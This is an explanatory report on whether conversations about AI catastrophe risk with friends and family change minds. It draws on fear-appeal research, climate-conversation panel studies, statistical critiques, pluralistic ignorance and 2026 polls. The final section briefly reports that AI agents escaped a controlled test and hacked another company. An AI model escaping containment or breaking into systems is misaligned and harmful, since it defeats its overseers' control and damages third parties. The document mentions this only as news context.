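# Talking with friends and family about AI risk: does it help, and what does it cost?

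## What people who fear an AI catastrophe are asked to do

Groups that campaign on the dangers of artificial intelligence often advise the public to talk about those dangers with friends and relatives. The advice is meant for people who want to know what they can do but do not work for an AI company or a government. Most research on whether such conversations achieve anything is about other subjects, mainly climate change, elections and health. Studies of conversations about AI are few and recent.

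PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to pause AI development, offers a typical list in *Take action*. It suggests that readers email a politician, join a protest, hand out flyers, donate, or study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It also suggests that they talk to the people in their lives, answer questions "and get them to act". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, gives the same advice in its own *Take action*, along with materials that readers can adapt. Its *Stand with humanity* lists telling friends and family as one of "two quick and concrete actions".

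People who fear an AI catastrophe are asked to talk about it in private conversations, in local groups and online. In a private conversation, the speaker knows the listener and can answer objections, but reaches only a few people at a time. A local group mostly attracts people who are already worried, so its effect on everyone else depends on what its members go on to do. Sharing a post or video online takes seconds and may reach hundreds of people, but few of them will reply. Campaigners tend to treat the three as near substitutes. *How can average people contribute to AI safety*, a forum post, recommends online discussion to anyone uncomfortable raising the subject at home. A preview version of PauseAI's *Get Involved* lists talking to a relative and posting on social media under the same heading, for people with an hour to spare.

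AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Researchers who take the prospect seriously point out that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any person, and that nobody knows how to reliably control such systems or keep them away from people who would use them to kill. Others regard the extinction scenario as largely speculative, and some of them add that it distracts the public from harm that AI already does, such as reproducing bias. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* bases that conclusion on three online experiments with 10,800 people. Surveys can't settle the separate question of whether the scenario is too speculative to worry about.

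### Fear without a remedy

What a frightened person does next depends largely on two beliefs. Self-efficacy is the belief that they can carry out an action, and response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the danger. A smoker may feel sure that quitting prevents cancer but doubt that they can quit. With conversation about AI, the doubt is usually about response efficacy. Almost anyone can bring up AI over dinner, but it is much less obvious that doing so makes a catastrophe less likely.

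The communication researcher Kim Witte built the extended parallel process model on these two beliefs in 1992 to explain why some frightening messages persuade people while others fail or backfire. According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems slight, they give it no more thought. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. American officials announced in 1988 that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but the public barely responded because people assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

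If the threat does seem serious, the person then judges whether anything can be done about it. Someone who believes in a remedy and in their own ability to use it takes precautions, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who sees no remedy tries to manage the fear instead, by refusing to think about the hazard, denying it, or deciding that the messenger is trying to manipulate them. Witte calls this fear control. In Witte's account, a greater perceived threat makes either reaction stronger.

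Witte calls the moment when perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy the critical point. A person with no confidence in the remedy reaches it at once, and a person with great confidence never does. Someone with moderate confidence, the most important case here, becomes more willing to act as the perceived threat grows, up to some level, and then gives up. Describing the end of the world ever more vividly to a hesitant relative, without suggesting anything more they could do, may push them past that level.

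Witte sees hazards that people both dread and poorly understand, such as reactor accidents, as combining high threat with low efficacy. AI catastrophe seems to be a similar hazard, though this extrapolates from work done in the 1990s. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Only 11% of respondents wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened. Another 43% asked about prevention and the consequences of exposure to radiation.

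Witte's theory counts angry protest by a reactor's neighbors as fear control, alongside denial, whereas PauseAI counts protest as action. Witte's classification makes sense for hazards that a person can avert alone, with sunscreen or a condom, but it makes less sense for AI, where only governments and companies can remove the danger and protest is one of the few ways to reach them.

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) described a field split between researchers confident that fear works and researchers confident that it backfires. The fullest test of the two kinds of efficacy is *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, all from experiments. In a randomized experiment, people are assigned at random to receive a message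 or not, so a later difference between the groups should come from the message and not from who chose to listen.

Bigsby and Albarracín express effects in standard deviations (roughly the typical distance between individuals and their group's average), which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. Frightening messages moved intentions and behavior by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to place the average recipient above about 62% of the comparison group. Messages that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't. Information on self-efficacy made no detectable difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). This goes against Witte's view that people need both, although only one of the 84 papers had varied self-efficacy by itself.

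Messages without a remedy generally didn't backfire either, and still moved people slightly in the intended direction. An earlier synthesis by Witte and Mike Allen, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that people reacted most defensively when strong fear was combined with low efficacy. *Appeals* (2022), an encyclopedia entry, concludes that fear persuades only people who already perceive high efficacy. These findings conflict partly because Bigsby and Albarracín coded the wording of messages, while the entry refers to what the audience believes. That difference limits how neatly the findings can be combined, but frightening people without offering a remedy seems to carry a real risk of avoidance, with weaker persuasion the more usual result.

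Four fifths of the messages in that pool concerned health. For the eleven comparisons on the environment or society, the topics nearest to AI, the effect was 0.06, close to zero. This is probably because no one can secure a safe climate just by following a leaflet's advice themselves. Tannenbaum (2015), a dissertation on the same subject, also found that frightening messages had more influence when they recommended something people do only once. Talking regularly about AI is not a one-time action like getting vaccinated.

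Judged by these findings, the campaigners' lists emphasize the wrong kind of efficacy. They focus on whether readers can act, and give someone who already knows how to start a conversation little reason to think it would matter. The Future of Life Institute tells readers that they have the power to do something and that the actions are quick. PauseAI vouches for the effect of one task, emailing politicians, which it calls "completely overpowered", but it gives no such assurance about conversation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more guarded in *Take Action*. It says that the way individuals talk can help keep the debate from turning partisan, but it also warns readers against doing something merely because something must be done.

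### The chain that the advice assumes

For a conversation to make a catastrophe less likely, four things have to happen in turn:

1. A worried person speaks.
2. The listener takes the worry seriously.
3. The listener speaks to others or acts.
4. Enough people act to move institutions.

When people pass on a concern about AI risk, the losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried person raises the subject with five people, two of them take it seriously, and one in four of those who do raises it with five more. Each speaker then produces half a new speaker on average, the next round adds a quarter, and the whole series adds up to one extra speaker. If half of those who took it seriously raised it with others, rather than a quarter, each speaker would produce one new speaker on average and the talk would keep going. Even talk that dies out can matter if some listeners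 write to a representative or vote differently.

Of all the steps they rely on, campaigners most take for granted that worried people will speak up. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, one of several conversation guides, acknowledges that the subject can feel awkward. Research on how badly people misjudge the number of others who worry, and on why people who feel outnumbered keep quiet, tests this assumption. So does the evidence on strain within families, since people will stop speaking up if the strain becomes too great.

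It is easier to measure whether listeners take the worry seriously, and there is some evidence on this for AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard talk and discussion. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But these people had chosen to attend and their median estimate was already 50%, so skeptical relatives are probably harder to persuade. The survey also had no comparison group.

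The Harvard survey is a very short panel study, meaning that it questioned the same people more than once. Longer panels can show which change came first, for instance whether people who talk more in spring worry more by autumn, but they can't rule out that something else, such as a run of alarming news, caused both. A randomized experiment can rule that out. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports one that randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth, used as the baseline, was a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk. Reading a text is still different from listening to a friend. The studies closest to that situation are a Yale panel study of climate conversations, work on trusted messengers and on children who changed their parents' views, and experiments with deep canvassing,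 which uses long, nonjudgmental conversations on people's doorsteps.

A listener may be convinced and still do nothing. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally increased word of mouth and advocacy. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found no difference in the uptake of tetanus vaccine. On AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to take a step such as signing a petition. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about extinction last. The researchers, who work for advocacy and policy groups, attribute this partly to people's avoidance of reminders of death. The method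 ranks messages only against each other, so the extinction messages may still move some people. The survey also measured what people said they would do, not whether they did it. The Yale study is relevant too, because it examines whether concern leads to more talk. More direct evidence comes from research on the step from talk to political action and from the spread of an AI researcher's resignation post in September 2026.

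The last step, from public pressure to policy, is the furthest removed from private conversation. Noah C. Wilson, in a forum post calling for a mass movement on AI safety, writes that "the levers of power respond to public pressure." Trippenbach and colleagues argue that democratic governments respond to public demand mainly on issues that voters rank as important. Voters rank AI low, and elites and institutions decide such issues. If they are right, conversations have to raise the priority people give to AI, because agreement alone is not enough. They also cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. That count leaves out the groups that failed, and it covers organized pressure, so local groups and organizing through friends are the best test of whether private worry can become something an institution notices.

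## The Yale study of climate conversations and its feedback loop

In 2015 a Yale survey program asked the same group of American adults twice, about seven months apart, how often they discussed global warming with family and friends. In *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) used the answers to argue that talking about the climate and accepting climate science each increase the other. If so, a conversation could keep having effects long after it ended, which is what people who advise talking about AI hope for. Neither the study nor the later work that bears on it covered the dangers of AI.

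The survey first ran from 27 February to 10 March 2015, with a nationally representative sample of 1,263 adults. About seven months later, 905 of them (72%) answered the same questions again, and the researchers used a statistical method to account for the missing answers. Respondents said how often they discussed global warming with family and friends, on a four-point scale from "never" to "often". They estimated what percentage of climate scientists think human-caused global warming is happening, which was the study's measure of perceived scientific consensus. They also said whether global warming is happening (yes, no or don't know), whether humans or natural changes mostly cause it, and how much it worried them, on another four-point scale.

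People who talked more in the spring gave higher estimates of scientific agreement in the autumn than people who had started with the same estimates but talked less. The coefficient was 0.080, meaning that talking one standard deviation more predicted an estimate 0.08 standard deviations higher. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) was 0.029 to 0.131. Higher estimates in the spring also predicted more talk in the autumn, with a coefficient of 0.100 (0.042 to 0.156). Goldberg and colleagues conclude that climate conversations draw people into a "proclimate social feedback loop".

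In the Los Angeles Times' *Q&A* (2019), Goldberg said that moving one step up the scale, say from "rarely" to "occasionally", predicted a rise of 2 to 3 percentage points in the estimate. At that rate, moving all three steps from "never" to "often" would add 6 to 9 points. The most common guess was around 50%, while studies put the real figure at 97%, so this would close less than a fifth of the gap.

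Campaigners care more about whether people worry than about their guesses at a percentage. People whose estimates rose also became more worried and more convinced that warming is happening and that humans cause it. People who began to talk more also worried more, but the researchers found no matching change in either belief. The indirect effect of talk on worry, which is the product of the link from talk to the estimate and the link from the estimate to worry, was 0.018. If one standard deviation of worry were about one point on the four-point scale (an illustrative value), a hundred people would each have to become one standard deviation more talkative for about two of them to move up one point in worry by this route.

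The indirect effects of talk on the two beliefs were similarly small, at 0.015 for whether warming is happening and 0.025 for whether humans cause it. The indirect effects that began with perceived consensus and ran through talk were even smaller, between 0.003 and 0.007. The researchers infer from this comparison that encouraging people to talk may be a productive way to start the loop, but it is hard to put much weight on the comparison. An indirect effect is calculated by multiplying the links along its route, so it can hardly be more certain than those links. The interval for the link from talk to perceived consensus runs from 0.029 to 0.131, yet the paper gives an interval of only 0.013 to 0.016 for the whole route from talk to believing in warming, and doesn't explain why it is so narrow.

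The study also tells us little about listeners. Respondents reported how often they discussed the subject, but not who raised it, what anyone said or what the other person thought afterwards. Any change the study detected was in the respondents, who may have been persuading themselves ("self-persuasion" is one of the paper's keywords). Someone could lecture a relative and come away more certain without changing the relative's mind. The Yale loop therefore runs within one person, and the study doesn't show that listeners go on to start conversations of their own.

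### Inferring direction from two surveys

Goldberg and colleagues used a cross-lagged model to work out whether talk or perceived consensus came first. Suppose two people both guessed in March that 60% of climate scientists agree, but one often talks about the climate and the other never does. If the talkers in such pairs generally guess higher in October, then how much people talked in March helps predict their October guesses, beyond what their March guesses already predicted. The model makes this comparison across the whole sample. It also tests whether people's March guesses help predict how much they talk in October, beyond what their March talk already predicted.

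Its two central equations are:

A₂ = s·A₁ + p·D₁ + e

D₂ = r·D₁ + q·A₁ + f

Here A is a person's estimate of scientific agreement and D is how often they discuss global warming, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The small numbers mark the first and second surveys. The stability coefficients s and r measure how closely people's later answers resemble their earlier ones. The cross-lagged coefficients p and q measure how well each variable predicts the other's later value, and e and f stand for everything else. Goldberg and colleagues found p = 0.080 and q = 0.100, and added further equations for belief and worry.

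Those additions are weaker evidence about what came first. A rise in someone's estimate between March and October first appears in the October survey, which also records their worry, so the timing can't show whether the higher estimate made them worry or the worry made them raise their estimate.

### When the loop fades and when it grows

Two positive cross-lagged coefficients form a feedback loop, but the loop doesn't necessarily grow. Suppose a heat wave raises both talk and perceived consensus by one standard deviation. The table shows the level of talk afterwards, using the paper's values for p and q and invented values for stability. Within each column, both variables have the same stability.

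| Months after the heat wave | Stability 0.60, no feedback | Stability 0.60, with feedback | Stability 0.95, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 14 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| 21 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 1.15 |

With a stability of 0.60, talk after seven months is 0.60 × 1 + 0.100 × 1 = 0.70. Feedback slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With a stability of 0.95, so little fades between surveys that the small contribution from perceived consensus more than makes up for it. In general, the loop grows only if

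p·q > (1 − s)·(1 − r)

The left side is 0.008 in the Yale study. If talk and perceived consensus are equally stable, their stability has to exceed about 0.91 for the loop to grow. At a stability of 0.60, the cross-lagged coefficients would have to be about 0.40, more than four times what the researchers found. Answers to a single survey question are unlikely to have a stability of 0.91 over seven months, and even a growing loop would stop when people reached "often". The Yale coefficients fit a loop that prolongs a change only temporarily.

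The effect of messages also appears to fade. *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, which began with a survey of 6,301 American adults, found that 40% of the effect of a consensus statement remained after 26 days. That loss would be surprising if higher estimates led to enough conversation to sustain them. The loss also suggests that the table's figure of 0.60 over seven months is too high, because a person's usual opinion may be quite stable while a temporary boost disappears within weeks.

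### The gateway belief model

Goldberg and colleagues focused on people's guesses about how far scientists agree because of the gateway belief model, a theory that three of the four had helped to develop. The model is based on the idea that people who can't assess the evidence themselves treat agreement among experts as a sign that a claim is correct. According to *The gateway (mis)belief model*, people often underestimate how far climate scientists agree, and correcting that mistake strengthens their belief in climate change and their worry about it, which then increase their support for public action. The model requires an expert consensus that people can pass on, and it is less clear that one exists for AI.

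*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reported that, in an experiment with 1,104 Americans, raising people's estimates of the scientific consensus increased their belief in climate change. Later experiments have given stronger support for the effect of consensus messages on people's estimates than for the effects expected to follow, such as greater support for public action. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with more than 10,000 participants, found that the messages substantially corrected people's estimates but shifted belief and worry only slightly, and did not directly increase support for public action.

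Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) found even weaker effects. They randomly assigned 1,048 people to a news article about climate change, the same article with a consensus message added, a consensus statement alone or a control condition. Both consensus versions raised perceived agreement, but neither changed any other climate attitude. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 260 people, too few to reliably detect an effect much smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt that the later effects are large, but it can't rule out small ones.

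The experimental case for the model also has a logical gap, because researchers can randomly assign a message but not what people conclude from it. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree may increase their worry by reminding them of the subject. Their estimate of the consensus would then rise alongside their worry without causing it.

In 2018, Kerr and Wilson challenged the model's order of events. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied with a cross-lagged analysis in which perceived consensus predicted later belief, and Goldberg and colleagues cite that reply in support of their own method. Defenders of the model can also explain the missing effect on support for action by pointing out that, in the model, support changes mainly through belief and worry. That explanation is fair, but it implies that the effect will usually be small, since each step in the sequence passes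 on only part of the change before it.

Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled the available studies in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* and found no evidence for another objection, that telling conservatives what scientists think moves them the other way. They did allow that some conservatives might resent the messages. In the 27-country test, the messages worked best on people who were less familiar with them and had less accurate estimates to begin with, including people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists.

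These experiments can't settle whether ordinary talk conveys the consensus at all. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes earlier studies in which people lowered their estimates of the consensus after reading material from skeptical organizations, or news reports that gave skeptics disproportionate space. A chat with a doubtful friend could have the same effect, and the Yale survey didn't ask which way the conversations went. Its average result was positive, but some conversations could still have made people less convinced.

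### Lasting differences between people

The most serious doubt about the loop comes from differences between people that hardly change over the years. Some people habitually talk about public affairs and also know more about what scientists think. Political party is another such difference. In *'They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It'*, a study of 805 people, 43.1% of Democrats had talked about climate change in the previous month, compared with 27.7% of Republicans. Party loyalty usually lasts longer than a seven-month study and is also correlated with people's views on climate science.

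Cross-lagged models handle such differences badly. *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, a study of loneliness and conspiracy beliefs, summarizes a critique of the standard model by Hamaker and colleagues. The model assumes that everyone fluctuates around one shared average, but people mostly fluctuate around their own averages. Researchers who use it may therefore mistake a lasting difference between people for an influence of one variable on another.

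An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 60% of the variation in each answer reflects a person's settled habits and the other 40% reflects passing moods. Suppose also that people's settled levels of talk and their settled estimates of the consensus have a correlation of 0.35, and that neither influences the other at all. The two answers then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, and the standard model gives a cross-lagged coefficient of

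(0.21 − 0.6 × 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21²) ≈ 0.09

in each direction. That is midway between the two coefficients in the Yale study, although the example contains no loop. The false result arises because one answer in March is an imperfect guide to a person's habits. Controlling for it leaves part of the habit unexplained, and the other variable seems to explain what is left.

A newer method, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, compares each person with their own average. It tests whether people who talk more than usual later give higher estimates than usual. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that this adjusts even for stable, unmeasured differences between people, as long as their influence stays constant. But the method needs at least three surveys, as *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* points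 out, and Goldberg and colleagues used two, so their data can't distinguish a weak loop from no loop.

The newer method often weakens a supposed feedback loop without eliminating it. In *Dynamic development of psychological resources among parents and primary caregivers*, a study of Chinese families, the standard model gave cross-lagged coefficients of 0.14 to 0.18 between resilience and personal growth. The newer model gave 0.07 to 0.11, and only the coefficients between the first two surveys remained statistically significant. If the Yale coefficients shrank in roughly the same proportion, they would fall to around 0.05, though this is a guess based on a study of an unrelated subject.

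Events between the two surveys also complicate the findings. Goldberg told the Los Angeles Times that Pope Francis was giving speeches about climate change across the United States in 2015, and that opinion shifted a lot as people heard more about the issue in the media. People who already talked about the climate probably followed that news more closely, so they could have learned about the consensus from television rather than from their friends. The measure of how often people talked is also rough, since "often" may mean every week to one person and a few times a year to another.

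No study seems to have replicated the loop by following the same people through three or more surveys. *Breaking the climate silence*, which draws on three waves of a national survey, found that worry, perceived risk, social norms and perceived consensus all predict how often Americans discuss global warming. This is consistent with the half of the loop in which beliefs lead to conversations, but it doesn't show whether the beliefs or the conversations came first.

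### Experiments with climate conversations

Better statistics can't fully replace an experiment in which researchers decide who has a conversation. Some years ago, the political scientist Mary McGrath thought of ending a lecture by encouraging students to talk to a climate skeptic over Thanksgiving. She hesitated because she knew of no research showing that it would help, according to the Institute for Policy Research's *Can Conversations with Friends Bridge the Partisan Divide on Climate Change?*

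McGrath then designed a program, which she reports on in *Disagreement Among Friends* (2025). She recruited eight pairs of friends or relatives, each with one skeptic and one advocate, mainly through a climate advocacy organization. Every week for four weeks, the partners read an excerpt from a popular book on climate change and then talked by video for 30 to 90 minutes. An online guide had them set a shared goal, ask each other questions and write down their reflections. No researcher sat in, but the pairs knew McGrath's team was recording them.

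All 16 participants answered six questions before the program, just after it and three months later. The skeptics moved toward their partners' views, and the change was statistically significant on four questions. The largest shift was in how high a priority climate change should be for the president and Congress, and it lasted through the final survey. Willingness to change one's own lifestyle shifted least, rising slightly and then falling back within three months. This is encouraging for AI campaigners, who mostly want governments to act. Participants said it helped that neither partner was trying to win.

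McGrath contrasts her program with one-time climate messages, which had limited effects in a meta-analysis of 76 experiments. The contrast is suggestive, but her study had no comparison group. The skeptics might have changed their answers because of the reading alone, or because they knew what their partners and the researchers hoped to hear. They had also agreed to spend four weeks on the subject with someone they liked, and were paid for it. The results may not apply to a relative who hears about AI risk over dinner without having agreed to discuss it.

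Conversations closer to everyday life have had less encouraging results. Fine (2022), in *Closing the concern-action gap through relational climate conversations*, notes that many climate groups urge supporters to talk to family and friends. Fine studied conversations between climate activists and non-activists they knew, comparing the non-activists with control groups. After the conversations, the non-activists reported more knowledge, a stronger sense that they could make a difference and a greater intention to act, but they took part in collective climate action no more than the control groups did.

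Fine's result matters more for the campaigners' advice than a small change in a consensus estimate, because it concerns the listeners and what they did. Most of them were already concerned about the climate, so persuading them of the danger was not the main difficulty. When activists talked about collective action, their listeners tended to feel more effective afterwards. This is only a correlation, but it fits the research on fear, in which warnings worked better with a remedy people believed in.

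Other researchers have controlled the conversation more tightly by leaving out friends and family. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants followed a script in brief doorstep conversations with 158 US residents. As the title indicates, the message shifted beliefs outside the laboratory too, although the sample was small and the messengers were strangers.

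A much larger experiment replaced the human speaker with a chatbot. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* drew on 1,947 people who had described a reservation about climate change. Of these, 15% thought the causes were natural, and 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss their reservation with a language model, to chat with it about an unrelated topic, or to have the unrelated chat and then read about the scientific consensus. This design can separate the effect of conversation from the effect of the facts alone, which neither the Yale survey nor McGrath's program could do. But a chatbot has no shared history with the person, and shared history is the main reason to expect friends and relatives to be persuasive.

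*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes a problem that even a large randomized trial with real friends would have. Random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a conversation, but conversations quickly diverge depending on who takes part and how they respond. This is a serious limitation for researchers who want to know what kind of talk changes minds. It matters less to a campaign group deciding whether to tell supporters to talk to their families, because the group controls only its advice, not what people say. The most useful trial for that decision would advise a random half of a group of worried people to raise the subject at home, then survey their relatives months later.

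## Misjudging how many others worry

Whether worried people bring up AI at home depends partly on how many others they think are worried too. Psychologists call beliefs about what other people believe second-order beliefs. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group make the same mistake about what the others think. A conversation between two worried people could correct that mistake without changing either person's view of the danger, because each would learn that the other worries too. Researchers have documented the mistake thoroughly for climate change but have hardly looked for it for AI catastrophe.

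The psychologist Floyd Allport first described pluralistic ignorance in 1924, according to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research. His student Daniel Katz found an early example among American college students. Most white fraternity members privately said they had no objection to admitting members of racial minorities, but they believed most other members did object, and they consistently voted against admission. Similarly, confused students in lectures don't ask questions because nobody else is asking, and each assumes the others have understood.

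People also tend to overestimate how similar others are to them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. They can do this and still underestimate how many others worry. Suppose 60% of a country is worried about something, but worried people guess 40% and unworried people guess 20%. Each group's guess leans toward its own view, but both guesses are too low.

### How a group misreads itself

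People judge what their country thinks by those they see and hear, but the most conspicuous members of a group are often untypical. Students at Vassar, a liberal American college, overestimated how liberal their fellow students were because the most liberal ones were also the most vocal. In a vegetarian dormitory, one conspicuous vegan helped to give residents a false idea of how strict the others wanted to be about food. The news and social media can mislead people in a similar way on a larger scale, because they give extra space to minority views that provoke fear or anger. According to the review, media exposure of climate change deniers is partly why the public underestimates how many people are concerned about the climate. With AI, the error could be in the other direction, because predictions of extinction are themselves extreme and frightening. Heavy coverage of them might lead people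 to overestimate how many others believe them.

A group can also misread itself because its members have recently changed their minds. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built a mathematical model of how this happens. Attitudes in the model run from −1 (firmly in favor of an old norm) to 1 (firmly in favor of a new one). After seeing how others behave, each person revises their belief about the average attitude. Without a further term for the benefits of the new norm, the revision is

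B′ = B + α(y − B) + β(x − B)

Here B is the person's belief about the average attitude, B′ is the revised belief, y is their own attitude, and x is the average behavior they observe among people who take a side. α measures how strongly people assume others resemble them, and β measures how quickly they learn from what they see.

In an invented example, alarming news moves everyone's attitude from 0 to 0.6, with α at 0.1 and β at 0.3. If public behavior changes to match immediately, B rises to 0.24 after one round and 0.38 after two, so people underestimate one another for a while even though nobody hides their attitude. But if those who speak in public remain evenly split, so that x stays at 0, B never rises above 0.15. This is one way the silence of worried people could make a temporary underestimate permanent.

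### Climate opinion in the United States and 125 countries

The most detailed American evidence comes from Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. They asked a national sample of 6,119 adults to estimate the percentage of Americans who were at least somewhat concerned about climate change and the percentage who supported various policies. They compared these estimates with the real percentages from national surveys that Yale researchers ran in the same year with the same polling company. All the surveys described the policies in the same words, so a flattering description should have raised actual and estimated support alike.

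| | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, returned to the public through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Support renewable energy projects on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low, depending on the question. The average estimates were below half among Democrats, independents and Republicans. People were no more accurate about their own state than about the whole country, which is some reason to doubt that ordinary contact with neighbors corrects the mistake. This is weak evidence, though, because most people in a state never meet.

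Sparkman told Princeton University (2022) that supporters who think they are outnumbered conclude that they can do nothing more, except perhaps persuade their peers. Their mistake lowers what fear researchers call response efficacy, the belief that an action will work. For example, someone who believes that most voters want the opposite will think it pointless to write to a representative.

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, found the same pattern around the world. They surveyed 129,902 people in 125 countries, with about 1,000 in most countries. Of those surveyed, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but on average they guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. People underestimated the figure in every country, according to Our World in Data.

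Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, reanalyzed the same data and found that these guesses were higher in countries where more people really were willing to pay. People seem to have a rough sense of how common this willingness is in their country, but they guess too low. The average underestimate ranged from about 44 percentage points in Guinea to 13 in France.

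Some of the gap may not be a mistake. Saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying, so part of the 69% may have exaggerated their generosity, and 43% could be a reasonable forecast of how many would actually pay. Guesses about percentages are also crude. Many of the American respondents answered around 50% or 25%, and anyone who says 50% because they have no better idea will underestimate a two-thirds majority. This can't explain the whole gap, since the average guess in both studies was below 50%. It matters for AI because the same habit would make people overestimate how many hold a view that only a small minority holds.

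### Telling people the true figures

If people hold back because they misjudge one another, telling them the real numbers should change what they do. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper about populations of AI agents, includes an optimistic summary of the human research. It says that behavior changed rapidly after interventions that simply revealed people's private beliefs, and cites a 2020 study of gender norms by Bursztyn and colleagues as an example.

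The results on climate change are less consistent. Powdthavee and Geiger cite eight earlier works and call the evidence mixed. They add that corrections tend to work best where the gap between real and perceived opinion is large. The messages about scientific consensus had a similar weakness, in that they often corrected people's estimates without changing their worry much, although those messages described the views of scientists, not fellow citizens.

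The model built by Gavrilets and colleagues suggests why people might accept a correction and still behave as before. In the model, a person speaks up for a new norm only if

b + k₁y + k₂B > c

A person speaks when b + k₁y + k₂B is greater than c, where b is the benefit of speaking, c is its cost, y is the person's own attitude, and B is what they think others believe. The weights k₁ and k₂ measure how much they care about acting on their own attitude and about matching others. Suppose b is 0, both weights are 0.5, and c is 0.5. Someone with a strong attitude (y = 0.8) who thinks opinion is evenly divided (B = 0) stays silent, because their total is only 0.4. If a poll raises B to 0.3, their total rises to 0.55 and they speak. Someone with a mild attitude (y = 0.3) stays silent even after the poll, because their total is only 0.30. Someone with a strong attitude but a cost of 0.3 was already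 speaking before the poll. The poll changes behavior only in people who were close to the threshold, so its average effect may be small even if everyone believes the figures.

The researchers expect accurate information to work best in cultures that tolerate dissent. Where norms are strict, they expect measures that make it safer to speak, such as anonymity or legal protection, to work better.

Corrections can also discourage people. If worried people overestimate how many others share their fear, an accurate figure will make them feel more isolated. Campaigners therefore need to know whether the public overestimates or underestimates how many people worry before they build a message on correcting the error. Conversations can also mislead, because a campaigner's friends are not a random sample of the country. Two worried friends who talk learn that neither is alone, but they may conclude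 that everyone agrees with them.

### What the polls of autumn 2026 asked about AI

In September and October 2026, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans how they felt about AI. A researcher had just left the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) report those organizations' own polls. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers an online survey of 2,064 adults by the firm Public First for Politico. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll by ABC News, The Washington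 Post and Ipsos, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers one by AP-NORC.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Statement or question, as published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | Worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Most Americans |
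| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days ending September 20 | Worry that AI companies "have not gone far enough" to prevent serious harm to society | 73% |
| Quinnipiac | Released September 30 | Concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Published in October | "A high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI" | 33% |
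| AP-NORC | Released October 8 | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% |

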